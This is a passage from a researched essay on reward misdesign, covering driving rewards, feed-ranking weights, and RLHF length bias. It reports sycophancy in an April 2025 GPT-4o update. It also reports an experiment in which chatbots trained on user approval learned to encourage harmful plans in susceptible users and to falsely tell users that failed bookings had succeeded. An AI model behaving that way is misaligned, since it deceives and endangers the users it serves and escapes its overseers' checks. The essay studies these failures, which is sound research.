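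This represents disagreement honestly, but it doesn't remove the need to act. Eckersley lists options such as waiting, asking a person or choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. Waiting also affects who lives, and a person who is asked faces the same four conditions. His argument against objective functions therefore supports referring hard choices to people better than it shows how to avoid violating the conditions. He also conjectures that powerful agents with fully certain, open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives mostly would not.

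## Driving rewards tested by the outcomes they rank first

Researchers found the hospital score's fault after health systems had used it and the traffic reward's fault after training controllers on it. A designer can catch some faults earlier by calculating the reward for a few outcomes whose order nobody disputes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023) for rewards that researchers had used to train driving programs. They surveyed 19 papers, studied ten closely and wrote to those papers' authors for missing details.

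### What a driving reward adds up

Most of these rewards are sums. At each time step, often a tenth of a second, the car gains points for progress or speed and loses points for things like jerky driving, leaving its lane or hitting something. A trip's score is the total over all its steps. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA used

r = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo,

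where Δd is progress along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, Δc is the change in collision damage, and Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues describe damage as running from 0 to 1. On that scale, wrecking the car completely costs as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress.

The relative sizes of two reward terms are harder to see when one is added at every step and the other only once. The reward for CIRL, a driving system from 2018, added the car's speed in km/h ten times a second and subtracted 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 points a second, so the penalty for hitting a pedestrian equals the reward for a sixth of a second of driving.

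### Crash, stand still or arrive

People find it hard to score trips consistently, but they can easily say that a parked car is better than a certain collision. Knox and colleagues therefore compared three imaginary trips. In one the car arrives, in another it stays parked, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. The table gives their estimates for CARLA, CIRL and three other systems: a 2020 planner for city driving, a 2018 program for crossing intersections, and LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

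| Reward | Crash halfway | Stand still | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | about −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but its later results follow from the figure in the table.)

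Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation ranked crashing above standing still. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where this matters less. In the city planner's reward, a stationary car loses points every second for missing its target speed, and it loses another 50 points if it runs out of time, the same as for a collision.

Comparisons like this can also expose a single bad term in a reward function. Rewarding the proportion of the route completed gives the same expected score to a taxi service that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

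### How many kilometres a crash is worth

A reward can rank crashing last and still accept far too many crashes in return for progress. The indifference point measures this. It is the mix of successful trips and crashes that scores the same as never driving. If G is a trip's score and p is the share of trips that succeed, then at the indifference point

G(still) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

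Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(still) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(still)).

Suppose a route is 10 km long, each kilometre adds 1 point, a crash subtracts 50 points and standing still scores 0. Arriving scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45. The formula gives 45/10, or 4.5 successful trips per crash. Those trips cover 45 km and the crashed one adds 5 km, so the indifference point is one crash every 50 km. A car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

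In this simple case, the indifference point is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants no more than one crash per 100,000 km would need a penalty 100,000 times the reward per kilometre. Penalties for delay lower the safety standard. If standing still carries a 5-point penalty, the indifference point drops from 50 km to about 32 km.

Only the intersection program and LeTS-Drive ranked the three trips correctly. Their indifference points were one crash every 0.11 km and every 1.02 km, respectively. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. They took that age group's rate of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2014 and 2015, the highest per kilometre of any age group, and multiplied it by 37. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as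 a drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

The comparison is rough, because the crash penalty in LeTS-Drive grows with the square of the speed, and the estimate assumes a crash at about walking pace. If the crash speed alone is raised to 10 metres per second, the indifference point rises to about 45 km. That is still far below the roughly 2,000 km per crash implied for the drunk teenager, so the conclusion holds.

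A practical reason for small crash penalties is that a program that drives badly at first may learn never to move if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver, or starting with a low crash weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They leave it to others to show that this works.

They also suggest putting every term in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Using money would make the trade-offs explicit, but adding unadjusted dollars can implicitly give the rich more weight, as it does in climate policy.

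### The remaining checks

The list has six more checks. The most common failure was reward shaping, or adding points for behaviour that should help instead of for the outcomes people want. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. One penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. A safe form of shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ is any score for situations, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting situation, so behaviours that start in the same situation keep their ranking.

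Designers can also check a trained program for reward hacking. They pick a trip in which the program behaved oddly, imagine the same trip without that behaviour, and score both with the reward function. If the worse trip scores higher, the reward function has a loophole.

Knox and colleagues treat the other four as warnings. A reward may leave out an outcome, such as passengers' comfort, or count one twice, as when it penalises both collisions and repair costs. A paper may describe its problem incompletely, and only one of the ten gave a thorough description. Finally, researchers may adjust the reward until their program behaves well, which can make the reward specific to one learning method and one length of training. All eight teams that explained their design process had adjusted their rewards in this way.

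### The same tests for rewards that add up people

For an aggregate reward, the designer can replace the trips with a few extreme distributions. One person might hold nearly everything, the worst-off might disappear from the data, or one person might be ruined while everyone else gains a little. Some comparisons need no theory of fairness. For example, a single pair of outcomes is enough to show that the inverse-income score for tax policy can fall when a rich worker gains and nobody loses. If two groups of equal size swap fortunes, an aggregate score should stay the same unless the designer meant to weight them differently, but with fixed Negishi weights it would change.

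Indifference points can also be applied to aggregate reward functions. Suppose 100 people consume 20 units each, and a policy cuts one person to 1 unit while raising everyone else's consumption by the same amount. The table shows how much each of the other 99 must gain for the score to stay the same.

| Aggregation rule | Gain needed by each of the other 99 |
|---|---|
| Sum or average | 0.19 |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.61 |
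| Harmonic mean | 4.75 |
| Minimum | No gain is enough |

Someone who has no opinion about logarithms may well have one about whether a gain of 0.61 each justifies ruining one person.

People will agree less often here than they do about crashes, because they differ on how much inequality to accept. The list also has to describe people's actual condition, and the designer then calculates the proxy from that description. Comparing two equally sick patients with different spending would have revealed the flaw in the hospital score, but the designer would have had to know about the difference in spending, which researchers established through an audit by group.

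### Scoring agreement with a human ranking

Comparing pairs of trips gives only a pass or a fail for each pair. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a paper that Knox co-wrote, turn the results into a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some trips, the designer ranks the same trips by reward, and the coefficient is

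σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In the driving example, arriving scores 10, parking 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of arriving and a 10 per cent chance of crashing scores 4, which ranks it above parking. Most people would presumably rather park, so one of the six pairs is ranked wrongly and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, even though the wrong pair determines whether a car that crashes on one trip in ten should drive at all.

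In a test of the coefficient, 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for a simple game about finding food and water. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure that later determined which agents were better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but a real expert's ranking may be wrong.

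*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a person's judgements and a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights in the reward. Six of them saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five practitioners' rewards. The difference was statistically significant, but with such small groups the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points.

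Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of it. This version limits the influence of judgements that the model can't fit. That reduces the effect of mistaken judgements, but it might also give too little influence to a minority whose judgements conflict with everyone else's. Both papers leave disagreement between experts to future work. Anyone who merges the experts' rankings will have to choose an aggregation rule and weights.

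### Distances between reward functions

Researchers can also compare two reward functions directly, but subtracting one function's values from the other's doesn't show whether they rank outcomes the same way. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the ranking, and two functions with tiny values of opposite sign are numerically close but rank outcomes in opposite orders.

EPIC, a distance introduced by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, first removes any safe shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen range of situations and takes

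distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two reward functions runs from 0 to 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) says that EPIC ignores differences in scale, constant shift and shaping, none of which changes the best policy, or way of behaving. Computing the distance requires no training. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward, provided that the situations chosen for the comparison cover those the agent meets. But EPIC can evaluate learned rewards outside the data they were trained on. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that their values are inaccurate there.

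*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that equal zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. These distances put upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance had a 0.86 correlation with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates in larger environments can be poor. In a simulated reaching task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of zero, although the estimates still put the candidate rewards in the expected order.

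Such distances work best when one of the two rewards is known to be right, which Gleave and colleagues say is rare outside benchmarks. They suggest that learned rewards are more likely to be correct when many of them lie close together. That holds only if the rewards don't share a fault. Several health scores trained on spending, for example, would lie close together because they share the same flawed proxy.

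### What a hand-picked list cannot reveal

A reward that ranks one clear pair of outcomes in the wrong order is faulty, but ranking that pair correctly doesn't show that it ranks others correctly. More comparisons help up to a point. In the food-and-water game, coefficients from 12 trips had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 trips, and using 100 trips raised this to 0.98. But all these trips came from partly trained agents, and a stronger optimiser may behave in ways that none of those agents did. Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to test sets in general, because a reward that is accurate on the test data may be wrong about the situations that arise when it is optimised.

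Extreme cases, such as the car stopped on the ramp, are therefore more useful than typical ones, but nobody can add a case they haven't thought of. Watching a trained agent doesn't fully solve this problem. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three destinations A, B, C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

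A list of test trips can also omit an outcome that the reward omits. If the trips record only distance and collisions, the people who rank them cannot object to a car that brakes late enough to frighten its passengers.

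## Engagement and approval counts in feeds and chatbots

Social media companies count clicks, comments and shares, and rank first the posts they expect to get the most activity. They seldom ask users whether a post was worth seeing. Chatbot companies can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each answer in much the same way. Most of this data comes from people who react often, and a click doesn't show whether the post or answer did the person any good.

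### How a feed scores a post

For each user u and candidate post i, the feed's models predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions. The feed then calculates

score(u, i) = Σₖ aₖ · pₖ(u, i),

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, such as a comment, and aₖ is the weight the company gives to that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, call weighted sums of this kind the most common approach in practice and cite public accounts of Facebook's and TikTok's systems.

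Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30. A reader has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The reader has a 5 per cent chance of liking an insulting political post and a 4 per cent chance of writing an angry comment under it. That post scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 and appears above the photo.

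How active a person is doesn't affect the order of their own feed, because multiplying all of their scores by ten leaves the order unchanged. Activity matters when the company makes one decision for everyone, such as choosing the weights. Suppose the company compares two versions of a feed by the total points that 100 users generate. In the new version, ten keen commenters each write one more comment, which adds 300 points, while the other 90 users each give two fewer likes, which removes 180. The total rises by 120, so the new version wins even though 90% of users respond to it less. People who read without reacting add nothing to the total, so their implied weight is zero.

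Jeunen and colleagues at the social media company ShareChat choose the weights by varying them at random and estimating which setting best advances a broader goal, such as long-term growth or keeping users. In live tests on two platforms with over 160 million monthly users each, their method beat the alternatives on several key measures. This makes the weights less arbitrary, but the broader goal is also a proxy, since people can keep returning to a service they wish they used less.

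### Why companies count engagement

Engagement is a tempting reward because ranking a feed involves so many choices. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that about 400 million new posts appear on Twitter (now X) each day, of which a user reads only a few hundred. No company could survey people about more than a tiny fraction of these posts.

The outcomes companies care about more also take a long time to appear. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google followed 2 million people who rarely visited a large recommendation platform. Only about 2.3 per cent became frequent visitors within five months. Over a longer period, the median time to do so was 14 weeks. A click follows a recommendation within seconds, but it is very hard to tell which of the many recommendations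 in those weeks caused someone to visit more often.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that could be observed sooner and that predicted more frequent visits, such as reading or watching a wider variety of topics. In live experiments, rewarding a recommender for encouraging this behaviour improved the long-term measure. The study is good evidence that some engagement signals help predict what people will do months later. It is weaker evidence about well-being, because the researchers treated more frequent visits as the sign of a better experience.

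### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

In 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and shared less than before. The company announced in January 2018 that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, with friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that such interactions would be better for people's well-being than passively watching videos. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show how the company measured MSI with a points system. The table gives the points for the first half of 2018, as reported in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

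| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(The Wall Street Journal's account, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), gives 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP, but otherwise the two agree.)

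Facebook could then multiply the points by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, nine times as much as a like at full value. "Significant" meant at least five different tokens (roughly words), or a photo or video in a share or message, so an insult could earn as many points as a condolence.

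Facebook set these weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who responded mattered more to them than the type of response. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a comment could still earn 30 points. Facebook also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how much more their authors would post. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which is useful to the company but isn't the same as what people find meaningful.

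According to Metz, an internal note from 2019 credited the new metric with increases in interactions, daily users and revenue. But Hagey and Horwitz report that many users Facebook surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt their feeds had got worse. An internal analysis that November found that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the comments were more negative. The same pattern appeared at 13 other popular publishers and sites.

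Publishers and political parties also changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own campaigns, and nobody compared them with similar parties that the change didn't affect. But their explanation fits the incentive, because a ranking that rewards comments can promote existing posts that start arguments and then encourage people to write more of them. Both effects weaken the link between comments and meaningful interaction, as Goodhart's law predicts.

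### How Facebook changed the weights

The original formula also gave a post credit for the comments and shares it was likely to get as it passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, lowering this credit for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, he would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging a correction to the MSI metric partly by whether it lowered MSI.

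Facebook also cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, in a change planned for about October 2020, to zero. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that "love" and "sad" were then worth two likes each. Other changes excluded deleted comments and single-character comments. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after "angry" dropped to zero, people saw less misinformation and used Facebook as much as before.

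Reason (2021) countered that "love" earned the same 5 points and that people used it about 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". Anger therefore did not dominate the total, but these counts don't show which posts gained from the extra points, because a post near the top of a political page might have many angry reactions and almost no loving ones. The emoji may also have been the smaller part of the problem, since a long angry comment earned six times as many points as an "angry" reaction.

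### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Facebook's documents contain few direct comparisons between what its ranking chose and what the same people would otherwise have seen. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison, made on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

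The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. As they expected, the tweets in the engagement ranking were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological list, each by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the ratings typically vary, here among the chronological tweets.) Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading the engagement-ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. The next table gives some other differences between the two lists.

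| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row is the most useful for judging the reward. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. In this study, users said they wanted the engagement ranking's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ranking's overall, and wanted its political tweets less. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political tweets.

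The audit measured effects at one point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also couldn't detect lasting effects on people's attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and others that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between parties. That study could not test whether ranking changes what people write.

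### Asking people what they want to see

Milli and colleagues next built a list of tweets from people's stated preferences. For each of the roughly 20 tweets in the study, a participant had said whether they wanted to see more like it (yes, no or indifferent). The researchers scored these answers 1, −1 and 0 and selected the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

The lists based on readers' stated preferences were less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement lists. They were also less partisan, mainly because they dropped tweets from the opposing side. They had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the opposing side. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy if the true objective includes a tolerable political debate.

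When two tweets were tied, the researchers favored the one that wasn't hostile toward the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The options were limited, however, because each list came from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform could search a much larger pool and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

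### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the trouble may come from particular kinds of engagement. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024, asked them about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with how strongly the feed promoted posts expressing them.

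People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the feed promoted from those accounts. The latter correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, it was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

The posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times the weight, replies would supply about two-thirds of the points if every other action counted as a like. A person who often argues with posts they dislike could therefore cause the feed to show them more such posts.

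This explanation is plausible but untested, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. They had value labels for only 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, so the finding about replies probably depends on about 65 replies. The feed may also have changed since 2024. A platform could test the explanation by lowering the weight on replies for some users and checking whether those users' feeds then fit their values better.

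### Ranking by agreement across groups

A feed can also combine the same reactions differently. Ranking by agreement across groups, often called bridging, favours posts that people on different sides approve of.

| Post | Approval in A | Approval in B | Overall approval | Lower group's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke at B's expense | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| News of a new bus route | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
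| Warning about a danger to B only | 20% | 95% | 35% | 20% |

The joke ranks first by overall approval, but the bus route ranks first by the minimum across groups, which is the lower of the two groups' approval rates. Using the minimum also gives a group of 20 as much influence as a group of 80.

The best-known example is Community Notes, which adds corrections written by users to posts on X. It does not ask raters for their politics. It estimates a position for each rater and each note from the pattern of past ratings, using a model of the form

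rating = μ + hᵤ + hₙ + fᵤ · fₙ,

where μ is the overall average, hᵤ is how generous rater u is, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note. When raters approve of notes from their own side, the product fᵤ · fₙ accounts for it. What remains is hₙ, the note's appeal to raters wherever they stand, and the system publishes notes for which this is high enough.

Community Notes shows that a large platform can use such a rule, but choosing corrections is a narrower task than ranking a feed. The tie-breaking test on Twitter supports the idea only indirectly, because it used readers' judgements of hostility rather than agreement between groups. The table also shows a clear drawback. The rule ranks the warning well below the bus route because A has no reason to care about it, even though nearly everyone in B wants it. The rule also protects people only along the division the model detects,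 so jokes about a third group will score well if the two main political sides both enjoy them.

Agreement across groups also requires people from different groups to react to the same thing. That works for a public post, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic: its answers pleased users excessively, both by flattering them and by encouraging doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks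 in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three new changes favours the flattering answer by 0.4. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

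OpenAI's diagnosis is an early assessment without published figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI defends the signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is probably true of most factual mistakes, but people can also give a thumbs-down to advice they needed but did not want.

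The tests before release looked good partly because OpenAI's standard evaluations did not include one for sycophancy. Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use in a trial with a small number of users also suggested that people liked the model. Because the training had rewarded thumbs ratings, high ratings were weak evidence that the answers had improved. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

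OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, then restored the previous version of the model. It said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. These measures address how OpenAI detects the problem, and they depend on managers being willing to overrule a favourable average. OpenAI had pointed out in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Adapting the model to each person could address this, but it creates another way for approval ratings to go wrong.

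### Harm to a small group inside a good average

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with other language models that played the users and rated its answers. Training then made highly rated answers more likely. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice on risky actions and political questions.

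At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour if it pleased them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in people who wanted support for it. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because the user couldn't see the error. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the susceptible users were not described as gullible.

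Training on approval can lead a chatbot to give susceptible users harmful encouragement. Suppose independent users approve of candid advice 80 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 20 per cent of the time, while susceptible users approve of candid advice 30 per cent of the time and of harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Approval, independent users (98%) | Approval, susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
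|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encouraging only with susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The third policy has the highest average, though only by 1.2 points, and the highest minimum, at 80 per cent compared with 30 and 20. A rule that protects the worst-off group would therefore make the problem worse here, although it helped the autocomplete users in the work of Hashimoto and colleagues. By this measure, susceptible users appear to be better served by harmful advice than by good advice. Changing the aggregation rule can't fix this, because the measurement is wrong for that group.

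General tests can easily miss such behaviour. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of finding no harmful ones. A standard benchmark may contain no susceptible users. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language on the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users, and its scores did not differ from the original model's.

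The researchers simulated all the users and described the two groups in easily distinguishable ways. Real people give less consistent feedback, and a company's model may have less information about them. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained this way can find a small group of susceptible users, but not how often commercial chatbots do so. Feedback from hired raters carries less of this risk because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

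One of the two repairs Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75 per cent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores might think the problem was fixed.

The second repair used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the bad material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that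 passed. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

A judge model was good at detecting openly harmful answers in the therapy and political settings but often missed subtler steering in the other two. The company also has to apply the judge to conversations like those in training, since other prompts may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Outside auditors usually don't have those conversations.

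## Answer length and output volume as rewards for language models

A model has little chance to learn which paid rater is judging each answer, but the raters may share a preference that training can exploit, such as a preference for longer answers.

### How length enters a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer y a score R(y), which the standard formula turns into a probability:

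P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = e^R(y₁) / (e^R(y₁) + e^R(y₂)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Raters may have good reasons for choosing longer answers, which often contain more information. But if they choose them even slightly more often, the reward model can predict their choices better by adding points for length. This gives length an implied weight, and the language model can then easily increase its reward by writing more.

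*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 7-billion-parameter language models on three data sets. WebGPT has human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, Stack has upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has conversation replies that a language model wrote to be either helpful or unhelpful.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
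| Pairs the reward model predicts correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

A mild preference for longer answers in the data became a strong one in the reward model. On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer matches the human preference only 55.7 per cent of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and relied heavily on a few easy pairs, where the longer answer usually won. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer.

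The last row of the table comes from a comparison that controls for length. The researchers sorted answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, though this figure is less certain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger penalty for drifting kept the answers shorter. The total gain was smaller in that case, but 15 per cent of it remained. Stack did better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

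### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. With L at 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 whether it is brilliant or nonsense.

Models trained with length as the only reward beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 per cent on Stack and 64 per cent on RLCD, as judged by language models that imitate human raters. Models trained with the learned reward won 58, 58 and 63 per cent. Since 50 per cent means no improvement, length alone reproduced six of the eight points gained on WebGPT and the whole gain on the other two.

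The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48 and 52 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty matters. Repetitive padding would take a model far from where it started, so the penalty may push it to add detail instead. Using a word count as the reward can produce much the same improvement in win rate, so a better win rate doesn't show that the reward model can recognise a good answer.

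The repairs had mixed results. One repair balanced the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to the standard ones 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62. Subtracting points for length prevented training from improving the reward on two of the three data sets. These are small models from 2023, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones, but balancing is a simple way to test whether a reward model has learned anything besides length.

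### An average that goes easy on long wrong answers

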